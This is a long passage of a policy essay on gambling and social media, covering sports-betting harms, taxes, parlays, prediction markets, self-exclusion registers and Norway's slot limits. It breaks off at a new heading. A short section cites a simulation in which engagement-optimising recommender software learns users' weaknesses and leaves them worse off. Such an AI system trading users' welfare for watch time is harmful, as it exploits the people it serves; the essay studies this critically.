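People who usually favour free choice disagree about what this boom means. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok, in *Should Sports Betting Be Banned*, argued that a bet is a form of consumption, like a cinema ticket, and that critics are wrong to treat it as a bad investment. When Taylor Swift played in Stockholm, people there saved less than people in Copenhagen, but nobody concluded that the concert had harmed them. Tabarrok applied the economist's inference from choice to welfare, writing that if people dip into their savings to buy a new product, that is evidence that they are better off.

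Tabarrok saw a weakness in the inference. Many people would take $100 today over $110 in three weeks, yet would choose $110 in ten years and three weeks over $100 in ten years. The extra wait is three weeks in both cases, but it matters more to them when it starts now. This pattern, called hyperbolic discounting, can lead a person to make repeated short-term choices that defeat her sincere long-term plan. Tabarrok was confident that short-term thrill-seeking drives much sports betting. But he denied that anyone had shown legalisation to be harmful on balance, because studies of savings don't measure how much people enjoy their bets.

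Zvi Mowshowitz, a former professional bettor, had hoped that legalising sports betting would do good, but he gave up that hope in *The Online Sports Gambling Experiment Has Failed*. He still dislikes most prohibitions and thinks most bettors plausibly get their money's worth, but he believes the large losses of a minority outweigh these small gains. He objects mainly to betting on phones. For someone prone to addiction, he wrote, a betting app is like a flask that an alcoholic has to carry everywhere, with notifications asking whether now is a good time for a drink.

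Mowshowitz also argued that spending on an ordinary product would mostly replace other spending, so a large fall in savings shows that bettors do not understand what they are choosing. But a large fall in savings does not show this, because people also sensibly pay for weddings and long holidays out of savings. A reader replying to Tabarrok gave a better reason to think betting is unusual. Meals fill people up and concerts take an evening, but nothing about a betting app limits how much a person can spend before she runs out of money.

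### Household finances before and after legalisation

States legalised sports betting at different times, so economists can compare how household finances changed over the same months in states that had legalised it and states that had not. Baker, Balthrop and colleagues (2024) did this with bank and card records in *Gambling Away Stability*. In the version that Tabarrok discussed, the average household, including those that never bet, spent about $25 more a quarter on betting and invested about $50 less, out of a usual $380 or so. In a 2025 summary covering 230,000 households, Baker and colleagues put the effect at about one dollar less invested for each dollar bet. Households short of money cut back more, ran up card debts and overdrew more often. A memo from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026) puts the fall in savings at $0.99 per dollar bet overall and $3.07 among households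 with low savings.

Losing a dollar on a bet cannot by itself reduce savings by three dollars, so the poorer households must also have earned less, spent more on other things or paid more on their debts. Tabarrok noticed a similar puzzle in the early version, where legalisation seemed to raise a household's other spending by more than $500 a quarter. He suspected that the states that legalised betting were already following different trends from those that didn't, since nine of the ten fastest-growing states had not legalised it.

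*The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio, 2024) used credit records for about 7 million Americans. Hollenbeck announced that bankruptcies had risen by roughly 28%, and Mowshowitz calculated that this would mean about 100,000 more a year, though he was sceptical. In the 2026 version, accepted by *Management Science*, allowing any legal sports betting lowered the average credit score by 0.7 points, and adding online betting where people could already bet in person lowered it by about 12.

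Daily Citizen's *Online Sports Betting Significantly Worsens Financial Health, Study Suggests*, an article from a Christian group critical of gambling, quotes the newer bankruptcy estimate: a rise of about 25% after online betting arrived, or one more bankruptcy per 10,000 financially active consumers and roughly 30,000 a year. The percentage has hardly changed, but the total is less than a third of Mowshowitz's. Stanford IFDM gives the rate as one per 10,000 per quarter. At that rate, 30,000 a year would imply that only about 75 million people were exposed. The early paper reported that credit card delinquencies eventually fell, as banks lent less, but the newer one reports a 27% rise.

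Goss and Mangrum found smaller effects on credit scores. The median score fell by about one point, and the share of people at least 90 days behind on a debt rose by 0.3 percentage points, from 10.7%. If the whole increase came from the 3% of people who took up betting, their delinquency rate rose by about 10 points, a large increase. But in counties just outside a state with legal sports betting, betting rose about 15% as much as in counties inside the state, while delinquency rose 58% as much. Goss and Mangrum take this to mean that financial distress spreads across borders more strongly than betting does. It could also mean that something other than betting was hurting those counties.

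However, InGame reported a study by the economist Mandel, who found that bankruptcies fell by more than the national average between 2019 and 2024 in 11 of 16 states that legalised early. That comparison does not adjust for other differences between states, so it is weaker evidence than Hollenbeck's. Online betting probably did push some people into serious debt, but nobody knows precisely how many.

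Some of the harm falls on people other than the bettor. Guo, Peng and Meyerhoefer (2026), in *Wagering the Bread Money*, estimated that legalisation in nine states left another 284,000 households without enough food. Mowshowitz cites a study in which domestic violence in places with legal betting rose by 9% on days when the home team unexpectedly lost. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *Legalizing sports betting is the right call* denies that betting harms others on a scale comparable to smoking and drinking. If the findings on hunger and violence hold up, the foundation is wrong, and the case for restricting betting does not rest on paternalism alone.

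Researchers using these designs can't distinguish Ruth from her contented neighbour Alan if both move the same amount from savings to bets. Even a bankruptcy might result from a risk that the bettor understood and accepted, though few people would choose to go bankrupt. To learn whether a choice was a mistake, researchers have to find out what the bettor expected and what she would give up to behave differently.

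### An experiment with 444 frequent bettors

Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025), in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, set out to measure both. In spring 2024 they advertised on social media for people who bet on sports at least weekly and had staked $100 or more in the past month. Participants had to answer three surveys over two months and link their accounts at up to six large sportsbooks, which let the researchers see nearly every bet. Of 6,155 people who qualified, 444 did everything the main analysis required. The median participant staked $153 a week, and more than a quarter staked over $1,000.

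Participants predicted how much they would gain or lose for every $100 they bet over the next 30 days. On average, they expected to break even but lost $7.50 per $100. After allowing for luck and careless answers, Brown and colleagues estimated that 9% of participants were too pessimistic, while 10% overestimated their returns by more than $20 per $100. Paying people for accurate predictions did not change their answers, which suggests that their predictions were sincere.

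Self-control is harder to measure, because people who say they bet too much may not care enough to do anything about it. Brown and colleagues therefore offered participants a choice between a fixed sum of money and a "Bet Less Bonus", which paid $6 for every $10 they cut from their average daily betting over 30 days. Cutting $10 a day means betting $300 less over the 30 days, so the bonus paid 2 cents for each dollar not bet. By varying the fixed sum, the researchers found the amount that each participant valued as much as the bonus.

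Someone who is content with his betting wants the bonus only for the money. For him it is like receiving a lump sum and then paying 2 cents extra on every dollar he bets. The average lump sum was $27.75, and the higher price would cost him $12.03 in payments and lost enjoyment, so he should value the bonus at $15.72. Participants valued it at $17.58, which means they would pay $1.86 for the push to bet less. They expected the bonus to reduce their betting by $274 over the month, so they would pay about 0.7 cents for each dollar they wanted to stop themselves from betting.

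Participants might have underestimated how often they would give in to temptation, which would make the 0.7-cent figure too low. But when Brown and colleagues compared how much people expected to bet with how much they did bet, the forecasts were, if anything, slightly too high. They concluded that participants knew about their self-control problems and that these were modest. False optimism cost participants about ten times as much as the self-control problems did.

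This result is awkward for Mowshowitz, whose case rests mainly on temptation, but the sample was poorly suited to testing his argument. The participants were 96% male, 82% had degrees and their average household income was $156,000. They also scored far lower on a questionnaire about gambling problems than weekly sports bettors nationally (2.9 against 6.8). People whose betting is out of control are probably less willing to show researchers their accounts, and the average could be 0.7 cents even if the problem is ruinous for a few people. Brown and colleagues say their study was too small to examine severe addiction.

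### Why limits and loss reports did little

The experiment also tested two remedies that sportsbooks favour. One is a weekly limit that bettors set for themselves and cannot lift immediately. This is a milder form of precommitment than self-exclusion registers, which bar a person from gambling altogether. Half of the participants had to enter a limit in each of their apps, though they could choose one too high to restrict them, such as $9,999,999. The limits they chose would have reduced betting by 3% on average, but their measured self-control problem implied that they would want a reduction of about 8%. Many did not know how much they would want to bet in the coming weeks and preferred to keep their options open. People who did not want to bet less almost never set a limit that would restrict them, so the tool did not harm those who did not need it.

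The other remedy is to show bettors their past results. Half of the participants saw how much they had actually won or lost per $100 in 2024, next to the figure they had remembered. The reports did not make them less optimistic on average, because most already knew roughly how they had done and expected to do better in future. Brown and colleagues suggest that bettors may attribute their wins to skill and their losses to bad luck.

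The chimes on a slot machine help give players a false impression of their losses, and displaying those losses corrects it. If Ruth resembles these bettors, she has no such false impression about last year. A warning about next month might help her more, but nobody has yet shown that such a warning works.

### Whether false optimism makes a choice less voluntary

Ruth's forecast looks like the mistake of Feinberg's patient, who believes a harmful drug is harmless. She expects to break even on an average evening of betting, but she will lose 7.5 cents for every dollar she bets. To correct her, an official need only compare her prediction with her results.

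But people are often overconfident when they open restaurants, train as actors or get married, and few would call those choices involuntary. If overconfidence were enough to invalidate consent, the state could interfere with almost any ambitious plan. Ruth also has the relevant evidence, since she remembers her losses. She draws the wrong conclusion from it, but a liberal society normally lets adults make that kind of mistake.

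Betting differs from marriage or a restaurant because the error is about a price, which bettors face over hundreds of bets and the seller can calculate. The error also affects how much people bet. Participants predicted that they would bet about 17% less if they learned that they were two cents per dollar worse at betting than they had thought. The researchers' model estimates an average reduction of about 11% for each cent. If that rate held over the full 7.5 cents, a typical bettor who saw the true price would bet about 44% as much as now (e^(−0.11 × 7.5) ≈ 0.44). This extrapolates far from answers to a hypothetical question, but it suggests that much of what Ruth stakes depends on a mistake and that she would still choose to stake a good part of it if she knew the price.

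Under Feinberg's sliding scale, the mistake matters more as the stakes rise, so a hopeful bet of $10 is voluntary enough, but betting the rent money in the same hope may not be. Optimism can also add to the pleasure, since a match is more fun to watch when you expect to win. Brown and colleagues count that enjoyment as real and treat only the misjudged cost as an error, which seems right.

Whether the company has manipulated Ruth depends on what it did to encourage her. Posting odds that she misjudges is not manipulation, but on Noggle's account, the company manipulates her if it invites her to expect a profit when its own records show that she will lose. Mowshowitz adds that sportsbooks turn away customers who show skill, so even a bettor who could win steadily might not be able to continue. He quotes a report that professionals keep their accounts open by imitating addicts. One of them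 uses a bot to log in between 2 and 4 a.m., so that he seems unable to get through the night without checking his bets. Rufus Peabody, a professional bettor, thinks the companies are looking for customers who will lose a lot rather than for addicts in particular, but looking for such customers still leads the companies to addicts.

### Internalities and a corrective tax

When a factory pollutes a river, economists call the harm to other people an externality. An internality is a harm that a person does to her own future self and fails to count when choosing. Ruth will keep betting until the enjoyment from betting one more dollar no longer exceeds what she expects to lose on it. Since she expects to break even, she continues until the last dollar brings no enjoyment, even though she loses 7.5 cents on it on average. Temptation leads her to bet slightly more, up to a dollar that she would pay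 0.7 cents not to bet, so that last dollar leaves her 8.2 cents worse off.

A tax can make a bettor act as if she recognized the true price of betting. Suppose she loses *c* per dollar staked on average, but overoptimism and poor self-control make her act as if the price were lower by *o* and *s*, or *c − o − s*. A tax of *t* raises this to *c + t − o − s*, which equals the true price when *t = o + s*. For the average participant, that tax is 7.5 + 0.7 = 8.2 cents per dollar staked. American taxes on sports betting came to about 2 cents per dollar in 2023.

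Brown and colleagues' own estimate of the best tax is lower, at 4.97 cents, because bettors differ. Suppose Ruth stakes $100 a week and overestimates her returns by 12 cents per dollar, while Alan stakes $300 and overestimates by 2 cents. Their average error is 7 cents. But if a tax makes both cut back by the same percentage, three-quarters of the betting it prevents will be Alan's, so his error should count three times as much. The best single rate is (100 × 12 + 300 × 2) ÷ 400 = 4.5 cents, which is too low for Ruth and too high for Alan. Heavy bettors in the experiment were also less overoptimistic than light ones. When the researchers assumed everybody was equally biased, their model gave a best tax of 9.12 cents.

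In the model, raising the tax from 2 to 4.97 cents reduces betting by about 30%. The gain is worth $5.70 per bettor per week, about half of what a hypothetical tax tailored to each person would achieve. Bettors are worse off unless the government returns the revenue to them in some form. Removing a fifth of people's overoptimism would do more good than the tax, but loss reports did not reduce it that much.

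These calculations assume that bettors notice the tax. Someone who believes that betting costs her nothing may not notice slightly worse odds. Sportsbooks have also generally offered the same odds across the country, so one state's tax might barely change the odds its residents get. Stanford IFDM's brief therefore recommends a separate fee that bettors can see. DraftKings, one of the largest sportsbooks, once planned to pass on New York's high tax as a surcharge but dropped the idea after customers objected, which suggests that people notice a fee when it is shown separately.

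Brown and colleagues also asked what it would take for participants to stop betting on their apps for 30 days. On average, people valued their betting at more than their overoptimism cost them, so a ban would leave the average participant worse off. The calculation leaves out severe addiction and harm to families, and the model counts betting as a true preference whenever the two measured biases don't explain it. Both make betting look more beneficial. For people like these participants, the comparison still supports raising the price of betting over closing the apps.

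### Parlays

A parlay is a single bet on several outcomes, called legs, that pays only if all of them happen. Its price is hard to see because the bookmaker's share compounds with each leg. The table below assumes that each leg has an independent 50% chance of winning and that a winning one-leg bet returns $1.91 per dollar staked.

| Legs | Chance of winning | Payout per $1 | Expected loss per $1 |
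|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $1.91 | 4.5¢ |
| 2 | 25% | $3.65 | 8.8¢ |
| 3 | 12.5% | $6.97 | 12.9¢ |
| 5 | 3.1% | $25.42 | 20.6¢ |
| 8 | 0.4% | $177.12 | 30.8¢ |

The app shows the payout but leaves the bettor to calculate the expected loss. Sportsbooks keep an estimated 20% to 30% of the money staked on parlays, compared with about 9% of the money staked on all bets. Stanford IFDM reports that in the few states with separate figures for parlays, they account for 25% to 35% of the money staked but 60% to 75% of sportsbooks' revenue.

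In the experiment, people who bet heavily on parlays overestimated their returns by 18 cents per dollar more than people who rarely bet on them. They also lost much more, which they did not expect. The difference remained when Brown and colleagues compared bets at similar odds, so a taste for long shots does not explain it. Parlays may confuse people, or people who are already overoptimistic may like parlays. In either case, the best tax is higher on parlays than on other bets, and it is more than three times as high if parlays cause the confusion.

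Parlays come close to failing the test that disguised losses on slot machines failed, since much of their appeal seems to depend on a misunderstanding that many buyers would mind. But someone may happily accept an average loss of 31 cents on a $1 parlay to enjoy the hope of winning $177. Requiring the app to show the expected loss before each parlay would leave her free to bet, though the failure of loss reports suggests that this may not help much. A higher tax or a limit on the number of legs would affect her as well as people who misunderstand the bet.

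### Whether bans feed illegal betting

Opponents of prohibition point out that Americans were betting long before 2018. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Why Banning Sports Betting Isn't the Answer* (2025) says legalisation gave bettors venues with consumer protections. Kent, in *Sports Betting Is Here To Stay, So Regulate Accordingly*, quotes a Seton Hall University study likening research on betting harms to a history of the end of Prohibition that counts the extra drinking but ignores the fall in mob violence.

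This criticism is fair for figures on legal spending, since a tenfold rise at licensed sportsbooks must include some spending by people who used to bet with illegal bookmakers. But it doesn't apply to the credit studies. Debts and bankruptcies would not have risen if legal betting had merely replaced illegal betting, so any rise that Hollenbeck and colleagues measured already accounts for the drop in illegal betting.

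The experiment gives a rough idea of how many people would go back to illegal sites. The bonus reduced participants' legal betting by 34%, and they reported moving only 4% of that amount to illegal sites. The 4% figure covers a single month, and people may not admit to illegal betting. Someone cut off completely by a ban would also have a stronger reason to look for an alternative than someone offered a bonus to bet less. Convenience also seems to affect whether people cross state borders to bet. Goss and Mangrum found extra betting among people who lived within 15 miles of a legal state and almost none among those 60 miles away.

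Mowshowitz wants tighter rules even though he accepts that they would mean more illegal betting. He would require people to place any sizeable bet in person, perhaps at a local sports bar. He thinks outright prohibition usually goes badly, but he sees a large difference between a legal vice that is advertised and effortless and one that is a nuisance to reach. The credit studies fit this idea well, since betting in person did little measurable damage and online betting did much more. The trip to the bar would take an hour that Alan would rather spend at home, but Ruth, on a calm evening, might be glad that betting took that long.

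A libertarian reply, *A parable to elucidate my disagreement with parts of Zvi's conclusion*, objects that people prone to addiction will switch to another product if they lose this one. Some surely will, but participants who received the bonus did not report gambling more in other ways, and a replacement that takes money more slowly would still be an improvement.

### Sports contracts on prediction markets

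A ban or tax on sportsbooks also has to account for a legal substitute, prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A contract on a football team might sell for 60 cents, so a buyer gains 40 cents if the team wins and loses 60 if it does not. Kalshi argues that its contracts are "swaps", financial products that the federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates, and that state gambling laws do not apply to them, so it offers them even in states that prohibit sports betting. Stanford IFDM reports that sports account for 89% of Kalshi's fee revenue, and that trading on Kalshi and Polymarket reached $61 billion between January and April 2026, more than in all of 2025.

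Courts disagree about Kalshi's argument. In August 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Nevada and held that trading Kalshi's sports contracts is gambling, as CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win* reported. By November three appeals courts had split on the question, and the law professor Steve Vladeck expected in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (2026) that the Supreme Court would soon have to settle it. In late October the CFTC sued Utah to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. The next day Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies.

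The CFTC has meanwhile been writing its position into its rules. *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026) describes an October rule that keeps licensed sportsbooks outside the definition of a swap and a proposal from the same month that would put event contracts inside it. On 4 December the agency approved a final rule on when event contracts are against the public interest, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026), but its announcement gave no details of the provisions. Until the Supreme Court rules, a wager on a match can be both a crime under state law and a financial trade under federal law.

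The legal label makes little difference to Ruth's autonomy. A contract priced at 60 cents shows the implied probability more clearly than betting odds do, and she is trading with other customers rather than against a bookmaker. But traders as a group lose the fees the exchange charges, and a clear price does not stop her from believing she knows better than the market. Mowshowitz thought most prediction markets were fairly harmless because, unlike sports betting, they do not offer new bets every day that pay off within hours. Sports contracts do offer such bets, so this reason does not apply to them. If a state taxed sportsbooks at 5 cents per dollar and could not tax the exchanges, some bettors would switch apps and be just as overoptimistic there.

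## Self-exclusion: when people ask to be stopped

Ruth and Alan may bet the same amounts and have the same bank records, but only Ruth is likely to accept an offer to block her from gambling. Several governments offer this through a self-exclusion register, a national list of people who have asked gambling companies to refuse their bets. Joining one is a form of precommitment, which means restricting one's own future options.

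### How the registers work

Denmark opened its register, ROFUS, in 2012. People sign up with MitID, the national electronic identity, so nobody can register a relative. The Danish Gambling Authority's *What is ROFUS?* explains that registering shuts a person out of all licensed gambling websites, casinos and betting in shops. Companies check the register whenever someone logs in, opens an account, walks into a casino or places a bet over the counter. Britain's GAMSTOP, which started in 2018, covers only online gambling, and every online company with a British licence must take part.

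| | ROFUS | GAMSTOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths on offer | 24 hours, one, three or six months, or permanent | Six months, one year or five years |
| Leaving early | Impossible, but "permanent" binds for only about a year | Impossible |
| How it ends | A temporary exclusion lapses by itself. To end a permanent one, the person must ask after at least a year and confirm 7 to 30 days later | It runs for seven more years unless the person telephones to end it |

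The Danish Gambling Authority's *FAQ about ROFUS* says the scheme's strength is that a registration "cannot be cancelled or deleted — even if you regret it." GAMSTOP's *My exclusion has expired. How do I remove it?* says its staff likewise will not lift an exclusion before the minimum period ends. After that, the block continues by default, so someone who picks six months and never telephones stays blocked for seven and a half years.

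When ROFUS reached 50,000 people in April 2024, just under two thirds had chosen permanent exclusion, according to SoloAzar's *50,000 Danish players have self-excluded from gambling in ROFUS* (2024). Another 17% had chosen six months, 12% three months and 7% one month, according to Lottery Daily's *ROFUS reports peak Danish self-exclusion* (2024). A year later the list had passed 60,000 people, most of them younger men.

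In Britain, Gamstop (2026) counted 614,738 people on its self-exclusion list in July, more than half of them for five years. Over 70% of new registrants were men, and nearly a third were under 25. Those under 25 tended to choose shorter exclusions, with 38% choosing the six-month minimum. Since late 2024, people who choose five years have been able to set the exclusion to renew automatically. More than half were doing so by the end of 2025, according to Focus Gaming News' *Sharp rise in gambling self-exclusions among younger people in the UK*.

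### Outcomes and evasion

The research company Ipsos surveyed 4,650 GAMSTOP users for an evaluation published in 2024. According to Focus Gaming News' *UK Gamstop self-exclusion scheme*, 78% said GAMSTOP had delivered the results they hoped for. Credit Connect's *78% say of GAMSTOP users say it delivers results* reported that three in four no longer gambled online and 48% no longer gambled at all, though many still felt the urge. The survey had no comparison group, and some users would have cut back anyway, since people tend to sign up when their gambling is at its worst.

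People most often get around GAMSTOP by gambling in person, which it does not cover, or on websites without a British licence. Focus Gaming News' *10% of Gamstop users turn to unlicensed operators during self-exclusion* reports a survey of 1,703 users in which 471 still gambled, including 300 in person and 200 on unlicensed sites. SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* (2025) puts the share using unlicensed sites at about 8%. Many of these sites advertise themselves as "non-Gamstop casinos". One woman told the regulator's researchers that she had searched for non-Gamstop casinos without wondering whether they were licensed. People who use unlicensed sites also lose the protection of Britain's stake limits and its ban on automatic play.

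The Gambling Commission's *Illegal online gambling* (2025) gives a much higher figure. Of 223 people who had ever used GAMSTOP, 40% said they had found a way to gamble on their own account while signed up. This can be consistent with the lower figures, because the survey covered only people who had gambled online in the past four weeks and so missed everyone who had stopped. If 100 people register, 75 give up online gambling and 10 of the other 25 get round the block, the evasion rate is 10% among everyone who registered but 40% among those still gambling online.

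The same problem affects *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023), a Swedish survey of 1,505 people who had gambled in the past year. Nine per cent had used Spelpaus, the national self-exclusion register, and 49% of those had gambled while on it, most often at online casinos. Of the people who gambled while excluded, 43% named lotteries, and the register does not cover lottery tickets sold in grocery shops. Among patients at a Swedish clinic, those who gambled despite their exclusion more often had other psychiatric conditions, according to *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder*, so a register probably works least well for the people in the most trouble.

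### Ulysses and the mast

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. He begs, and they tighten the ropes. The crew have two conflicting orders from the same man, and most readers think they serve him by obeying the first. A company that refuses Ruth's bet at midnight is in the crew's position. It overrides the choice she makes at that moment because she earlier told it to.

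The economist Thomas Schelling's essays on self-command from the 1970s and 1980s help to explain why Ulysses needed a crew. A promise to yourself is hard to enforce because you can always release yourself from it. Schelling described a clinic in Denver for people addicted to cocaine. A patient could write a letter confessing to drug use and leave it with the clinic, which would post it if a random test found cocaine. One doctor addressed his letter to the board that could take away his medical licence. A self-exclusion register is gentler, but it too gives the power of release to somebody who will refuse to use it. If Ruth only deletes the app, she keeps that power, because she can install it again in a minute.

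The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a reason to think that Ruth's instructions represent her better than her midnight bet does. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he distinguished first-order desires, such as the desire to bet, from second-order desires, which are about which desires to have or act on. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving, so when he takes the drug he acts against a will that he has made his own. A willing addict has the same craving and is happy with it. Ruth resembles the unwilling addict on the nights when she bets and hates doing it, while Alan resembles the willing one, if he is an addict at all. A register helps Ruth act on her second-order desire without affecting Alan.

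Gary Watson, another philosopher, objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only one more desire. Ruth might also wish that she cared less about thrift, and then it is unclear which wish reflects what she really wants. Watson proposed looking instead at what a person values, meaning what she would defend as good in a calm moment. The two tests give the same result for most people who join a register, but not for someone who signs up only because her family despises gambling, and who wants to lose the desire to gamble but doesn't think it is bad.

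### Whether the earlier self should decide

Even if Ruth meant what she said when she signed up on Sunday, she may want the opposite on Monday. It is not obvious why her earlier choice should override her later one merely because it came first. Mill's argument about slavery supports this doubt, since a choice made years ago is poor evidence that someone still finds its results endurable.

Schelling himself doubted that the earlier self is always right. He discussed a woman who tells her doctor to withhold pain relief during childbirth, whatever she says later, and then demands it. She is in an extreme state, but she also now knows how much it hurts. In Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a great estate signs it over to the peasants in advance. Only his wife can revoke the document, and he makes her promise never to do so, even if he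 asks. In middle age, calm and well informed, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thought that she might reasonably feel bound to the young man, but the older man has changed his mind with his judgement intact.

The case for obeying Ulysses's first order rests on why his wish changes and how long the change lasts, not on which order came first. The song causes his wish to steer towards the rocks, and he learns nothing from it that would make them a better destination. He predicted the wish accurately, and it will fade once the ship has passed. When all of this is true, a person is worse placed to judge during the temptation than before it, and will afterwards agree with their original decision. A gambler's urge at 1 a.m. to win back the evening's losses fits this description well, but a settled wish, three years after self-excluding, to put £5 on the cup final does not.

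Denmark's rule for ending a permanent exclusion separates these two cases fairly well. If Ruth asks on a bad night, her request has no effect unless she repeats it at least a week later, and few passing urges would last that long. Under Britain's five-year option, she would be refused whether she was calm or desperate. That is harder to defend as respect for autonomy, although she could have chosen six months instead. Also, if people could leave early by seeming calm, a desperate person could pretend to be. It also helps that Ruth, unlike Mill's slave, gives up only one product and can still spend her money on other things.

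People may not be calm when they sign up, either. Gamstop found that during the 2026 World Cup, registrations usually fell while England were playing and rose afterwards, especially on the next working day. Some of those people had probably thought about their lives, and others were probably just upset about a loss. Neither register makes anybody wait before joining. If the only aim were to find each person's considered preference, a waiting period would make as much sense for joining as for leaving. A better reason to require one only for leaving is that a needless exclusion stops someone from betting for a few months, while a needless delay in joining could lead her to lose her savings.

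None of this supports excluding people who have not asked to be excluded. Germany's national register also includes people whom others have put on it, and *Mandatory Third-Party Exclusion of Individuals with Gambling Problems in Germany* is about these exclusions. Because such an exclusion doesn't carry out the gambler's own earlier wish, it needs a different justification, such as evidence that the person's gambling is no longer voluntary or that a family is losing its home.

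### Norway's compulsory limits

In 2001 Norway had about 19,000 slot machines, many of them in supermarkets, shopping centres and bus stations. As worries about addiction grew, the government decided to give the state company Norsk Tipping a monopoly on them. Private owners challenged the plan in court. While the case continued, the government banned the machines from taking banknotes in July 2006. It won the case and had all the machines removed a year after the banknote ban. The replacements, called Multix, arrived mainly from 2009. There were about a fifth as many, and each required a personal card, which let the company enforce an upper limit on losses and let players set lower limits or exclude themselves.

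*Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) used telephone surveys of about 28,000 people to estimate how many had gambled in the previous 12 months.

| Share who took part | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any gambling | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |
| Slot machines or Multix | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Games in bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
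| Foreign websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Online casino games, bingo and scratch cards | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.6% |

Some players moved to bingo halls, where similar machines remained, or to foreign websites, but these increases were tiny compared with the fall in slot play. The result looks slightly less favourable when measured by revenue. In 2005, slot machines brought in about 5.3 billion of Norway's 11.7 billion kroner in gambling revenue, or 45%. By 2008 total revenue had fallen by 3.8 billion, or 33%, so other games had made up for a little over a quarter of the lost slot revenue.

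Calls to the national helpline for problem gamblers fell much faster than revenue, from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008. The share of people with at least a moderate gambling problem dropped from 5.5% to 3.6% over the same years and to 3.0% by 2013. It was back up to 4.5% in 2019, after gambling on mobile phones had spread, although the surveys used different methods. Removing the machines very probably reduced harm for several years. Norway's decline was steepest just as the machines were losing their banknote slots and then disappearing, and a separate study that followed frequent slot players found that half gambled less or stopped. However, Engebø and colleagues had no comparison country, gambling was also declining in Sweden and Denmark, and only 4% to 10% of the people the surveyors tried to reach took part.

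It also overrode the choices of many people who were simply playing a machine at the supermarket. Alan would have lost his favourite game even though there was no evidence that he was confused or compelled. The limits on the new machines are easier to defend to him, because he can keep playing up to a ceiling he may never reach. If he does reach it, the limits stop him, and soft paternalism doesn't justify that if he knows what he is doing. Norway has to argue instead that the limits help the people who lose the most money much more than they hurt Alan.

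Requiring every player to use a card also made voluntary limits enforceable. People could not exclude themselves from anonymous coin-operated machines, because the machines had no way to identify them. When Norsk Tipping began offering online casino games in 2014, it required all customers to set a personal loss limit below a fixed ceiling. The ceiling stops them from setting a meaninglessly high limit, as the American bettors could.

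### Why so few people sign up

Few people join self-exclusion registers. Even in Hull, the British city with the highest rate, only 2.8% of residents are on GAMSTOP. Frequent American bettors mostly declined to set limits that would restrict them. For many of the people who don't sign up, the simplest explanation is that they are content. Self-exclusion seems to reach the people it is meant for, and very few others want it. Håkansson and Komzia's figures imply that about 2% of Swedish gamblers with no sign of a problem had ever joined Spelpaus, compared with 4% of those at low risk, 17% at moderate risk and 38% of problem gamblers.

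That is evidence against justifying a ban by what gamblers secretly want, but it is much weaker evidence about the 62% of problem gamblers who had not joined. Some of them may want to carry on. Others may want to gamble less rather than never, as 51% of GAMSTOP's users did when they registered, but a register only lets them block gambling completely. People also have to foresee their own weakness to guard against it, so someone who always believes that tomorrow will be different never signs up. GambleAware's *The role of self-directed tools and strategies in reducing gambling harm* links low use of such tools partly to obstacles to finding them or continuing to use them.

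In a Norwegian experiment, the gambling company Norsk Tipping randomly assigned heavy losers to receive a telephone call about their gambling, a letter or nothing. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* reports that over the next year, expected losses fell by 30% among those who got calls, 13% among those who got letters and 7% among those who got neither. The people who got calls were also more likely to lower their own loss limits, which they had always been free to do and which the company left up to them.

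## Social media feeds and users who stay longer than they wish

A self-exclusion register suits a product that a person can give up completely, but few people want to do that with social media. Suppose Ruth opens an app at eleven at night to look at her sister's holiday photographs, which takes two minutes. At midnight she is watching videos by strangers and wishes she had gone to bed. She has spent no money, so a cap on stakes or a tax on losses would not help her, and a block on the app would also hide the photographs.

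More than 5 billion people use social media, for an average of over two hours a day, according to *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026). If choices reveal preferences, these people must value it highly. Economists have tested this inference by measuring how much less people use their apps when they can set limits in advance, and by asking what people would pay for everyone around them to leave an app at once.

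### How companies learn what prolongs use

Several features may have kept Ruth awake. Endless scrolling loads new posts before she reaches the bottom of the page, so she never reaches a natural stopping point. Autoplay starts the next video unless she stops it. Notifications bring her back after she has left. A streak counts the days in a row on which she and a friend have exchanged messages and resets to zero if either misses a day, so a day off would end the streak for both of them. Software also predicts how likely she is to watch, like or comment on each post and puts the ones she is most likely to respond to first.

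A company can find out that these features work without knowing why. In an A/B test, it shows one version of the app to a random group of users and another version to a second group, then compares what they do. If people with autoplay watch for 33 minutes a day and people without it watch for 30, autoplay adds three minutes, and the company can then test how long the pause between videos should be. The ranking software also learns from every video that Ruth finishes or skips, so it can adapt the feed to her, whereas a slot machine has the same reels for everybody.

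How long a user watches doesn't show whether she was glad to have stayed. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulates software that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and aims to have the user watch it to the end. Some features of a video, such as its genre, match the user's tastes, and others, such as cliffhangers, play on the user's weaknesses. Software with full information about both got users to finish about 77% of its videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else. Software that picked whatever each user would enjoy most left them better off, though they finished only 46%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including that cliffhangers give no pleasure. Software that started with information only about users' tastes did them more harm over time, as it learned their weaknesses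 from what they watched.

### A user in two minds

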